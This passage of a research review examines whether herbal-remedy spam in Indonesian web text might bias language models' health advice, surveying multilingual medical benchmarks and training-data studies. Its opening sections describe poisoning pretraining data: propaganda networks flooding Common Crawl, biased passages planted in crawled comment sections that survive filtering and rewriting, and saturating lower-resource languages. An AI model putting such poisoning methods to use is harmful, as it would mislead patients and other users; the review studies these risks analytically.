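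Even 47,000 pages is a realistic number for a determined publisher. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) tracked English-language articles in Common Crawl from Pravda, a network of sites that spreads pro-Russian propaganda, and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says this will "almost certainly" skew models' answers, but a count of pages in the raw crawl can't show that, because filters may remove many of the articles and other news reports compete with the rest.

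No such count exists for Indonesian herbal spam. The 127,000 spam pages in the earlier invented example would be nearly three times the dose, but that figure depends on the assumption that a third of health pages promote dubious remedies. If only a twentieth did, there would be 19,000 spam pages.

### Why natural spam may have a weaker effect

The vaccine articles all dealt with one subject, while herbal sellers write about diabetes, gout, impotence and many other complaints, so even 127,000 spam pages might include only about 10,000 on diabetes. On the other hand, the corpus containing the vaccine articles also has a great deal of medical research to counter them, and Indonesian has much less such text.

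Spam is also repetitive, which makes it easier for developers to remove, but repeated text that gets through can still do harm. In the brand experiment, the researchers used only 40 passages for each pair of companies and repeated them many times, and the models still picked up the bias. Duplicate filters tend to miss sales pitches that a chatbot has reworded, and these could have a similar effect.

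Quality filters seem to do little to target biased text specifically. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* simulated adding biased passages to the comment sections of crawled pages, then ran a standard English filtering process. About 5.5% of these pages passed, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with their original comments, so most of the loss was unrelated to the bias. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, about two-thirds of the planted claims survived this rewriting.

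The same researchers suggest that attackers could more easily saturate the web in a lower-resource language, because it has less other text. This is plausible for Indonesian spam, but they trained their models only in English.

A more direct test would remove real spam instead of planting false text. Researchers could have pharmacists and a classifier find the remedy spam in an Indonesian corpus, train one model with it and one without it, and compare their health answers before and after post-training. A third model, trained with a similar amount of unrelated text removed, would show whether any difference came simply from having less text. The Persian experiment included this control. Removing the sentences about the test subjects, 8.5% of the text, cut accuracy in Persian from 46.6% to 32.4%, while removing a similar amount of unrelated text left it at 47.2%.

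## How accurate health answers are in different languages

The strongest commercial models now answer health questions almost as accurately in Chinese as in English, and their accuracy is only a few points lower in languages with much less text online. Small models that people run on their own computers do far worse, sometimes dangerously so. Few of the tests include Indonesian, and most could not detect a model's bias towards herbal remedies.

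### Checking health claims

In the simplest tests, a model judges whether a health claim is true. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence health advice accuracy varies across languages and contexts*, used 1,975 claims that British or EU regulators allow sellers to make about foods. GPT-4o-mini translated the claims into 21 languages. In the paper's February 2026 version, seven models judged each claim three times, and the majority verdict counted.

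Most models did well in most languages. Accuracy was lower in Persian, Hindi, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish, and two of the models, Mistral and Phi-4, tended to do worse the more a language differed from English. The researchers chose the 20 languages with the most web content and added Hindi. Indonesian is probably among the 20, but they did not single it out as weak.

All 1,975 claims are true, which makes the scores hard to interpret. A model that answered "supported" every time would score 100%. If Indonesian spam had made a model more likely to accept claims that natural products improve health, its score on this test would probably rise. A low score in Persian means the models rejected true claims, perhaps because the translation was poor.

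Garg and Fetzer also tested the models on 9,088 claims from PUBHEALTH, a US dataset in which journalists had labelled claims true or false. The claims were in English, so the results can't support conclusions about other languages. In an earlier version of the study with six models, error rates ranged from 28% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 44% for Phi-4. GPT-4.1, added later, did better than all six. Because PUBHEALTH includes false claims, an Indonesian version would be more useful than the food claims for finding a skew.

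### Examination questions

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, GlobMed-Bench, of 56 models in 12 languages. The models answered multiple-choice questions, many of them from medical exams, and judged whether one medical statement followed from another. The languages include Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, but not Indonesian.

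Across all the languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 77.3% right and GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, got 76.0%. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), gpt-oss-120B, got 74.7%. The weakest got about 20%. Nearly all the models did clearly worse in the four African languages than in English.

Extra medical training helped some models and hurt others. MedGemma-27B scored 64.8%, compared with 58.8% for the general model it builds on, but several other medical models lost accuracy, some by more than 20 points. Training on medical questions in all 12 languages helped much more, raising one 4-billion-parameter model from 43.8% to 62.2%. Some of that gain may come from practice with the test's format, since the training questions came from the same sources as the test.

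*HealMed* used 1,000 questions from those sources in nine languages, and two medical experts checked and corrected every translation. Fourteen models did the multiple-choice and inference questions. Ten wrote answers to open questions, which another language model scored from 1 to 5:

| Language | Average accuracy compared with English | Open answers scoring below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3% |
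| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1 to 6.5 points lower | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 points lower | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 points lower | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 points lower | 59.7% |

These averages hide a large difference between models. The five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 79% to 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their averages in the other six languages. None of the other nine models averaged more than 60% in those three languages.

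Thai scores are probably the best guide to how models would score in Indonesian. MADLAD-400 has less than half as many cleaned documents in Thai as in Indonesian, yet the Thai scores in *HealMed* were close to the Japanese and Chinese ones. A typical model might therefore lose around 5 points on exam questions in Indonesian, and a strong proprietary model less. This estimate covers only medical knowledge. Exam questions rarely mention advertised products, so a model could do well on them and still recommend an advertised capsule.

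*Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on medical questions from XMedBench in six languages and more general questions from CrossMMLU in seven. The models scored lower in several lower-resource languages, especially on questions about spatial anatomy or culturally specific terms, but they did not consistently score highest in English.

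One reason may be that XMedBench does not use the same questions in every language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's Hindi and Arabic questions are translated from English, while those in the other four languages come from local material. If the Chinese exam is easier than the English one, a model will score higher in Chinese even if it is equally good at both languages.

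*Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2025) avoids this problem by using some Polish exam questions that professionals had translated for foreign candidates. GPT-4o came close to human performance on the exams, though scores still differed between languages. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found that the gap between Arabic and English grew as the tasks became more complex. The models' reported confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were correct, so a patient can't rely on a confident tone to identify the correct ones.

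### Tests in Indonesian

*IndoNutriQA* (2026) is one of the few medical tests written for Indonesian. Its 137 test questions cover clinical nutrition, such as diagnosing a nutritional problem from a patient's measurements. Models received the questions either alone or with five worked examples.

When given no examples, models tuned on Indonesian did no better than multilingual ones. Sahabat-AI-Llama3-8B, an Indonesian model, had an F1 score of only 26.8. The best-scoring model was given five examples and was not trained on the dataset. Some models with medical training in English did comparatively well, and *IndoNutriQA* suggests that this training taught them clinical reasoning that general Indonesian text does not teach. If so, medical training in one language could improve answers in another, but the finding is based on two models, and the medical model BioMistral-7B did not fit the pattern.

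The questions have no English version, so the low scores don't show how much worse the models perform in Indonesian than in English. The earlier test on medical scans compared the two languages and found a clear gap, but it required models to read images. Neither test includes questions about whether a herbal product can replace a drug.

### Open questions from patients

Multiple-choice tests do not examine the paragraphs of advice that a chatbot gives a patient who asks about metformin. XLingEval, from 2024, was an early study of such answers. Scientific American reported that GPT-3.5 and a medical model called MedAlpaca were more likely to answer incorrectly in Mandarin Chinese, Hindi and Spanish than in English. Both models are now long out of date. Georgia Tech described the study as a warning to non-English speakers not to use chatbots in place of doctors.

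Schlicht and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, 426 health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. GPT-4o divided each answer into five parts and judged whether each part agreed with the English version. The share of answers that did not fully agree varied between models:

| Part of the answer | German | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to the question | 15–27% | 18–35% | 20–38% |
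| Health benefits | 31–54% | 44–63% | 36–62% |
| Guidelines and evidence | 38–74% | 49–78% | 42–72% |
| Individual caveats | 60–78% | 66–86% | 63–82% |
| Professional advice | 47–81% | 48–83% | 43–77% |

These figures make the inconsistency look worse than it is, because a part counted as inconsistent if it agreed only partially or was missing from one of the answers, and Turkish answers often left out guidelines or caveats. Rewording a question in English might also change the caveats, so it is unclear how much of the inconsistency comes from the language. The study didn't measure accuracy, so answers that agreed could both be wrong.

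The automatic grader, GPT-4o, also could not reliably distinguish contradiction from partial agreement, one of the differences that matter most, so Schlicht and colleagues merged all kinds of disagreement into one label. Even then, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was only moderate in German (a kappa of 0.50), though higher in Turkish (0.66) and Chinese (0.71).

One of their examples is close to what the spam hypothesis predicts. Asked about glacier milk powder and hangovers, a model answered in English that the powder "is not a proven remedy", but in Turkish that it can relieve the symptoms. In another example, the English answer was more favorable to the remedy. It described a trial in which curcumin, a compound in turmeric, improved memory, while the German answer mentioned only that some studies suggest a possible benefit. A few examples aren't enough to tell which pattern is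 more common.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, found almost no difference in accuracy between English and Chinese. In May 2025 they asked 11 public chatbots 150 yes/no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary infections. The chatbots were right 95.3% of the time in English and 93.8% in Chinese, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers told the models to act as a committee of experts who could say they didn't know, accuracy fell to about 91.5% in both languages. They counted "I do not know" as wrong, which may explain part of the fall.

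The chatbots gave 78 wrong answers in English and 102 in Chinese, out of 1,650 answers in each language. Scores this high leave little room for a difference between the languages, so harder questions might reveal a larger gap. The Chinese questions were translated from English, and Chinese speakers may ask about different treatments.

Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, tested newer models on harder material. Six flagship models, including ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 36 questions in English and Chinese about a disease in which bone in the hip dies. Orthopaedic specialists scored all 432 answers. Clinical accuracy was similar in both languages, and the only safety problems were minor omissions. ChatGPT's Chinese answers had more of these omissions and gave patients less practical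 guidance than its English answers. None of the models met the researchers' readability standard for patients in either language.

Cao and colleagues found no seriously unsafe answers among the 216 in each language. This is reassuring, but even if the answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.4%. The upper limit is somewhat higher because the six models answered the same 36 questions. The researchers also left web search on, so the results reflect both what the models had learned and what they found online.

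*AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared how ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answered questions about diabetes medication in English and Arabic. People who fast during Ramadan may need to change their doses or when they take them. Of 276 answers, 77% fully followed the medical guideline and 11% conflicted with it or were unsafe.

ChatGPT was slightly more accurate in Arabic, averaging 1.72 out of 2 compared with 1.54 in English. Gemini was more accurate in English (1.74 compared with 1.52). With about 46 answers for each chatbot in each language, chance could explain both differences. The 11% is more worrying, because a mistake about a diabetes drug can do immediate harm.

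### Rare diseases in ten languages

Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, found steady results on a very large set of cases. They described 4,917 real patients with 360 genetic diseases in English, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B, a medical model, then listed the most likely diagnoses. The share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the first three was:

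| Model | English | Other nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 25.4–28.6% |
| Meditron3-70B | 20.9% | 19.9–24.0% |

The differences between languages were statistically significant, as small differences often are with so many cases, but they hardly matter in practice. For the first ten diagnoses, Meditron3 did worst in English. Since most medical text is in English, this is good evidence that models can apply knowledge from English to questions in other languages.

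The test required less language ability than an ordinary conversation would. Experts had translated a standard list of symptoms, and a program inserted them into fixed sentences. The models gave their diagnoses in English whatever the language of the question, so the test didn't measure how well they write in other languages. In a smaller check in Italian, German and Spanish, GPT-4o answered in the language of the question.

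Each of the ten languages makes up at least about 1% of Common Crawl, so the result doesn't extend to languages with less web text, such as Hausa or Zulu. It may extend to Indonesian, which has more cleaned text in MADLAD-400 than Mandarin Chinese does. But few sellers advertise cures for rare genetic disorders, so the models were probably trained on little spam about them in any language. The models could perform consistently on these disorders and still give skewed advice about diabetes or gout.

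### Health workers' questions in Rwanda

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (*Nature Health*, 2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues had 101 community health workers in Rwanda record questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, rather than starting from English questions. The workers asked about patients like those they usually see, and 5,609 of their questions were usable. Expert reviewers scored answers to a random sample of about 500 questions on 11 criteria, including safety-related ones such as whether an answer left out important information.

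Five models and local clinicians answered the questions. Gemini 2 Flash outscored general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and every model beat the clinicians in English. On 105 questions in Kinyarwanda, four of the models averaged 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced unusable answers. The English scores came from different questions, but the sampling was random, so the two sets should be about equally hard.

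The comparison with clinicians may make the models look better than they are, because reviewers seemed to prefer long, structured answers and the clinicians wrote short ones. The clinicians scored well on leaving out irrelevant material but poorly on including everything important. A doctor's correct two-sentence answer could score lower than a chatbot's answer that lists every possible precaution.

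Even so, the drop was only 0.15 points, which is strong evidence that a good model can give useful medical advice in a language with little text online. But the questions came from health workers who wanted help with a case, and a patient who half believes an advertisement might get different answers.

### Small models on local computers

Some clinics and patients have no reliable internet connection and use small models that run on ordinary computers. Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, compared five of these, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, with a frontier model (one of the most capable available) from Google. They asked 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1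 for a harmful one:

| Models | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small local models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The drop in the local models' performance is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample. The rate of harmful answers is less certain, because the two raters often disagreed about what counted as harm. The first rater judged 38% of answers harmful in Hausa and 5% in English. One rater counted garbled text as harmful if it didn't tell an emergency patient to go to hospital, and the other usually did not. After Oladimeji and colleagues set a rule for these cases, the Hausa figure was 25%.

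There is much less evidence on the frontier model than it appears from the table. The five local models each answered 12 questions in two languages, which accounts for 120 of the study's 128 responses. That leaves only 8 for the frontier model, because many of its calls failed. The published averages add up exactly if those 8 were answers to the tuberculosis questions, four in each language. The model's Hausa score of 1.75 would then come from three correct answers and one partly correct one.

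In *HealMed*, which has far more data, the proprietary models did well in Swahili and Zulu and most of the other models did not. This supports the same contrast, so Oladimeji and colleagues' conclusion is probably right, even though their own test of the frontier model can't establish it.

For each disease, one of their questions asked whether a traditional preparation was enough to treat it. These questions are the most similar in any of the studies to the one from Surabaya, but there were only three, and the sickle cell question used a Yoruba word that confused the models.

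The failures in Hausa also look more like very poor command of the language than the work of herbal sellers. Llama 3.1 answered some Hausa questions in Swahili, and the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma mostly timed out. These models should handle Indonesian better because there is much more text in it, so their Indonesian mistakes may be more fluent and harder for a patient to spot.

### Which gaps have narrowed

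The gap between English and Chinese has nearly closed for leading models on common health questions. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 made noticeably more mistakes in Chinese than in English. The 11 chatbots from May 2025 and the six flagship models from 2026 performed about equally well in both languages. The studies used different questions, so they can't show exactly how much models improved.

*HealMed* includes one direct comparison between model generations, in which GPT-4o refused to answer 1.5% of the open questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, and GPT-5.4 refused none in either. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on open questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu (4.35 out of 5) than in the six other languages (4.31).

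Open-weight and medical models have not caught up. In *HealMed*, all eight that answered open questions did worse in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, and two of the Qwen models scored more than a point lower. In Swahili and Zulu, half or more of the answers across all models had problems with medical terms. Yang and colleagues found Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu difficult for every model they tested, the newest of which date from 2025. *HealMed* does not include Wolof or Yoruba, so it does not show whether newer models have improved in those languages.

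### Problems with translated questions

Most of these tests translate English questions and keep the English answer key. *HealMed* compared raw machine translations with the experts' corrected versions to measure how much translation errors distort the scores. It adjusted for small changes in the English scores, which translation could not have caused.

The experts rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average. Correcting them still raised or lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. The Thai change is almost as large as the 5.9-point gap between Thai and English, so a gap of that size on a machine-translated test could come largely from the translation.

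Yang and colleagues' results suggest the same. On datasets originally in English, models scored significantly lower in most other languages than in English. On datasets originally in Spanish, the gaps between Spanish and other languages with plenty of text were notably smaller. Models may do somewhat better when a question is in its original wording, and most medical tests were originally written in English. Models did much worse in the African languages in both comparisons, so translation explains little of that gap.

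Correcting a translation can also lower the scores an automatic grader gives. In *HealMed*, answers to open questions scored lower with the experts' corrected translations than with the machine translations in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The grader may give higher scores to the literal wording that machine translation produces. The differences were small, about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, so they don't change the main results.

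Even a perfectly translated health test can have the wrong answer key for another country. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that advised Indian women on sexual and reproductive health. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, marked some of the chatbot's suitable answers as wrong because the test's criteria followed Western practice. One answer lost credit because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the US, and another because it left out US federal law on breastfeeding.

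This objection complicates research on herbal spam. Africa Health Check, another benchmark that Bui and colleagues describe, criticises models for defaulting to Western treatments where many people rely on traditional medicine. A chatbot that recommends a herb might score better on such a test and worse on one that follows international guidelines, and researchers could count its answer as either cultural adaptation or the influence of advertising.

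Bui and colleagues suggest separating facts that should be the same everywhere, such as how a drug works, from advice that can differ by country, such as when to screen for a disease. Whether a leaf capsule can replace metformin is clearly a factual question, while advice about taking ginger for mild nausea could reasonably depend on the country.

Experts disagree about how much health answers should vary between languages. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favoured adapting answers to the local culture, while doctors and language-technology researchers were divided. The survey didn't include any country much like Indonesia. Nobody has tested which approach leads patients to better decisions.

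### Why accuracy scores can miss a sham remedy

A multiple-choice exam might include a question about the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, with metformin, warfarin, amoxicillin and omeprazole as the options. A model trained on thousands of advertisements for a capsule would still pick metformin, because the capsule isn't one of the options. It would get a perfect score on such questions but could still recommend the capsule to a patient who asked about it.

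Yes/no questions about treatments can reveal a skew, but only if researchers count the two kinds of error separately:

skew = (useless treatments endorsed − useful treatments rejected) ÷ number of questions

In an invented test with 50 useful treatments and 50 useless ones, a model could be equally accurate in two languages but skewed in only one of them:

| Result | English | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
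| Useless treatments endorsed | 3 | 6 |
| Useful treatments rejected | 3 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Skew towards treatments | 0% | 6% |

Researchers could rescore the answers to Wu and colleagues' 150 questions this way without running new tests. A skew would not prove that spam caused it, since a model may answer yes more often in a language it handles less well. Finding the cause would require other methods that trace answers to their sources.

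Open-ended answers are the most realistic test, but a grader that checks only facts can miss a sales pitch that contains no false statements. The grader should also record whether the answer promotes a product and whether it tells the patient to keep taking metformin. No one seems to have published a test like this in Indonesian.

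## Why health answers differ between languages

A model can answer health questions worse in one language than in another even if it never learned from spam. At least five things could cause a gap: spam in the training text, too little training text, knowledge that does not carry over from English, poor translation of the test, and real differences in medical guidance or tradition. All five can lower an accuracy score by the same amount, so researchers have to look at which questions a model gets wrong, and in what way, to tell them apart.

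### Spam in the training text

The best evidence that ordinary web pages shape a model's medical errors comes from English. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, studied 12 disputed claims, such as that magnets relieve arthritis. They searched open web corpora for pages containing both keywords of a claim, took up to 100 where the words were close together, and had GPT-4o judge whether each page supported or opposed the claim. The main measure was

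support share = supporting pages ÷ (supporting pages + opposing pages)

Their estimates for Dolma, one of the corpora, include:

| Claim | Supporting pages | Support share |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 330 | 66% |
| Fluoride in drinking water causes cancer | 5,000 | 61% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% |
| Chelation (a treatment for metal poisoning) treats cancer | 780 | 20% |

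None of the three models with known training corpora denied the claims about magnets or fluoride. When asked directly about chelation and cancer, all the general models tested correctly answered that there was no reliable evidence. Across the claims, the models' false answers followed the share of pages supporting a claim more closely than the number of those pages. A few hundred supporting pages may therefore have more effect than tens of thousands if very few pages oppose the claim. The table implies that about 100,000 pages oppose the vaccine claim but only about 170 oppose the magnet claim.

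Most of the supporting pages came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. If only the sellers of a herbal capsule write about it, its support share will be close to 100%. But 12 claims is a very small sample, and the models were small and are now old. People may also write more approving pages about claims that sound plausible, and a model could accept such claims for reasons other than those pages.

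The wording of a question also made a large difference. The general models supported 10% of the claims when Jia and colleagues asked whether there was any evidence for them, and 31% when the questions assumed they were true. A patient who asks how the capsule cures diabetes may get a worse answer than one who asks whether it does.

Spam can explain a gap between Indonesian and English health answers only if the support share for sham remedies is higher in Indonesian. That seems likely for Indonesian brands, but nobody appears to have measured it.

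### Too little text

A model may answer poorly in a language because the relevant facts rarely appeared in its training data in that language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,197 general facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each fact and the answer. The chance of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of this count, with a correlation of 0.93.

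The errors that result may be mostly omissions. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* tested two Llama models on general questions, checking answers for expected keywords and rating how incorrect they were (lower is better). The results from *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) for three of the languages were:

| Language | Keywords covered, 8B model | Incorrectness, 8B model | Keywords covered, 70B model | Incorrectness, 70B model |
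|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 1.04 | 97% | 1.09 |
| Hindi | 51% | 1.50 | 77% | 1.13 |
| Hebrew | 27% | 1.93 | 69% | 1.44 |

In Hindi, the larger model left out far more than in English but was hardly more incorrect. In Hebrew, the smaller model left out more and was also more incorrect, so a serious enough lack of text, or of skill in the language, seems to cause false statements as well as omissions.

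The amount of text doesn't explain everything. Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, had GPT-4o translate 442 medical exam questions from English and Chinese into four other languages, then put them to four models:

| Language | Text in the ROOTS corpus | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 79 GB | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 75 GB | 10.3% |
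| Hindi | 25 GB | 4.6% |
| Bangla | 19 GB | 7.2% |

Arabic has almost as much text in ROOTS as Portuguese and four times as much as Bangla, but accuracy fell furthest in Arabic. ROOTS is only a rough guide to these models' training data. Han and colleagues think Portuguese benefits from its similarity to other languages with plenty of text. If so, accuracy fell further in Arabic partly because the models transferred less of what they learned in other languages to it.

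### Knowledge that stays in English

A model can answer less accurately in another language even about subjects that English text covers very well. For subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* reports results from two models in its Persian experiment. Of the facts that the models knew in English, the one trained on the full Persian text got 82% right in Persian, while the one whose Persian text never mentioned the subjects got 51%. English text alone was therefore a poor substitute for Persian text on the same subject.

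A model may contain a fact even when it fails to give it in a particular language. *PolyFact* (2026) cites studies of models' internal workings which suggest that some of these gaps arise because the model fails to connect the question to the stored fact, or fails to put the answer into the right language. In that case, having the model work out the answer in English before it replies in Indonesian should help, but not if the model never learned the fact.

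Indonesian may benefit more than Persian or Arabic from what a model learns in English, because it uses the Latin alphabet. For Arabic, Greek, Japanese and Korean, Liu and colleagues could predict whether OLMo would recall a fact from its document count alone, with 80% to 84% accuracy. For Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet, accuracy was only 60% to 64%. They suggest that the model knew many of the rarer facts in these languages through English. This transfer mostly helped with certain kinds of fact involving names, so it may help more with the name "metformin" than with an explanation of why stopping the drug is dangerous.

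Transfer can also fail in the other direction. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) describes cases where a model answers a question correctly in its original language but gives a plausible, wrong answer when the question is translated into English. A model might therefore answer a question about an Indonesian plant more accurately in Indonesian, and a researcher who treated its English answer as correct would count the better Indonesian answer as an error.

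### Translation and wording

Part of a gap may come from the test itself, as the corrected translations in *HealMed* showed.

Researchers often check a translation by translating it back. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, did this for 41,475 translated health claims and compared the results with the original English. The average similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical, and no language averaged below 0.87, so gross mistranslation probably doesn't explain most of the errors they found. Back-translation is a weaker check on details, because the same model translated in both directions and could turn an odd Persian term back into the right English one. The similarity score may also barely change when a translation loses the word "not".

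In their study of how consistent health answers are, Schlicht and colleagues had native speakers review 50 translated questions each in Chinese and Turkish. The reviewers were satisfied with 98% of the Chinese translations but only 84% of the Turkish ones. However, averaged over the four models, the direct answers in each language disagreed with the English ones about 28% of the time. Bad translation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for those disagreements.

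An accurately translated question can also differ in tone from the original. For *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,320 versions of 60 low-risk medical questions in English and Chinese, varying how formal and how medically informed the writer sounded. They scored answers from five models, including GPT-5.4, from 1 to 5 for missing information. Less informed wording made all five models' answers less complete, by an average of 0.12 points. Chinese answers were on average 0.15 points more complete than English ones, and only Llama 3.3 gave less complete answers in Chinese.

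Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 of these answers, so answers can differ in how much they omit without differing in accuracy. Omissions can also vary for reasons unrelated to how much text exists in a language. For example, if an Indonesian test used patients' everyday wording and the English test used a textbook's, the wording alone could produce more omissions in the Indonesian answers.

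### Different guidance and traditions

Answers in two languages can differ and both be right. Bui and colleagues compare guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. US doctors combine bone density with a tool that uses about 10 variables to estimate the risk of a fracture. The tool in German-speaking countries uses bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables. A model that described the first tool in English and the second in German would look inconsistent, but each patient would get the locally correct answer.

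However, language is a poor guide to location. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires. This is less of a problem for Indonesian, since most people who ask health questions in Indonesian presumably live in Indonesia. Researchers can therefore check the answers against Indonesian guidelines.

Medical tradition could explain some herb recommendations. *Herbal Medicine Usage During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Indonesia* reports that ginger and turmeric were the most commonly used plants, and describes ginger's traditional uses for nausea, coughs, pain and digestive trouble. A model could learn these uses from recipes, family blogs and newspaper columns that sell nothing. But tradition is a poor explanation for an answer that names a capsule brand, promises results in two weeks or tells the patient to stop taking metformin, because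 sellers write such things far more often than people passing on home remedies do.

### Wikipedia articles and answers in five languages

Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A*, tried to connect models' health answers to a likely training source, Wikipedia. They used Google search trends to choose health topics and collected the articles in English, German, Italian, Turkish and Chinese. GPT-4o-mini then split the articles into single facts and matched these between English and each other language. For 502 topics, they found:

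| Language | Facts | English facts with a match in this language | Facts in this language with a match in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 205,468 | – | – |
| German | 118,268 | 23% | 98% |
| Italian | 96,342 | 27% | 54% |
| Turkish | 47,711 | 34% | 92% |
| Chinese | 6,155 | 7% | 59% |

English clearly has the most material, but the program that matched facts between languages was imprecise. It found English matches for about 116,000 German facts, but German matches for only about 48,000 English facts. Several German facts can match the same English one, but the program's errors probably account for part of the difference.

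The articles also cited different sources. Articles in every language commonly cited US health agencies, but the German articles often cited German agencies too, such as the national public health institute.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote 2,901 questions, each about a fact that appeared both in English and in one other language. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next-80B and Aya Expanse 32B answered every question in both languages. Schlicht and colleagues translated all non-English answers and excerpts into English and compared each answer with both Wikipedia excerpts using AlignScore, a program that estimates how well a reference text supports an answer.

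The answers matched the English excerpt better in all 24 combinations of model, language and question version. Llama's Turkish answers, for example, scored 30.9 against English Wikipedia and 27.4 against Turkish Wikipedia, while its English answers to the same questions scored 21.6 and 17.0. Asking in Turkish brought the answers closer to both texts, so it doesn't show that the model had switched to Turkish sources.

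Two features of the scoring favour English. When several English passages matched a fact, Schlicht and colleagues counted only the one with the highest score. Excerpts in other languages went through machine translation, which may have lowered their scores. The differences were under 7 points in every combination, so these features could explain a good part of them.

Longer and fuller Wikipedia articles were at most weakly associated with better-supported answers in German, Italian and Turkish, and at most moderately in Chinese (a correlation of up to 0.34). The association should have been stronger if a lack of text were the main cause of poor answers. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, though, because models learn about health from many sites besides Wikipedia.

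In a final experiment, the models answered the questions in English with extra text in the prompt. This was either the matching excerpt from the other language's Wikipedia, translated into English, or ten research articles from the medical database PubMed. The researchers searched PubMed for the topic together with a nationality, such as "allergy" and "Turkish". Llama's scores, with the match to the other language's excerpt before the match to the English one, were:

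| Other language | No extra text | Wikipedia excerpt | PubMed articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 17.3 / 22.5 | 78.7 / 59.2 | 23.5 / 33.7 |
| German | 16.9 / 18.7 | 80.7 / 27.6 | 23.8 / 34.7 |
| Chinese | 22.4 / 28.1 | 83.1 / 51.4 | 29.8 / 43.7 |
| Italian | 16.8 / 21.8 | 76.8 / 41.0 | 24.6 / 40.1 |

When the prompt included the Wikipedia excerpt, all three models' answers became closer to the other language's text than to the English text. This is strong evidence that models follow text in the prompt, but it is unsurprising because the researchers scored the answers against the same excerpt they had supplied. When the prompt included the PubMed articles, the answers stayed closer to English Wikipedia in every language. The articles were often irrelevant and made some models' answers uncertain. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) likewise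 found that extra evidence does not reliably improve medical answers, and that its effect varies with language and model size.

The lean towards English Wikipedia is mildly reassuring about spam, since a model that relied mostly on local web pages would presumably lean that way less. But each question concerned a fact that both articles contained, so the study could not show which source a model follows when the two disagree. Nobody checked whether the excerpts or the answers were medically correct, and the study did not include Indonesian.

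### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about Indonesian answers:

| Cause | Typical error | Where it should be worst | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Endorses a remedy that sellers advertise in Indonesian | Heavily advertised remedies, languages with a large commercial web | Removing sales pages from the training text |
| Too little text | Omissions and scattered mistakes | The smallest languages, rarely discussed subjects | More sound text in the language |
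| Weak transfer | Lacks facts that the model gives in English | Languages unlike English | Working out the answer in English first |
| Poor translation | Answers a slightly different question | Questions with difficult medical terms | Having a professional correct the question |
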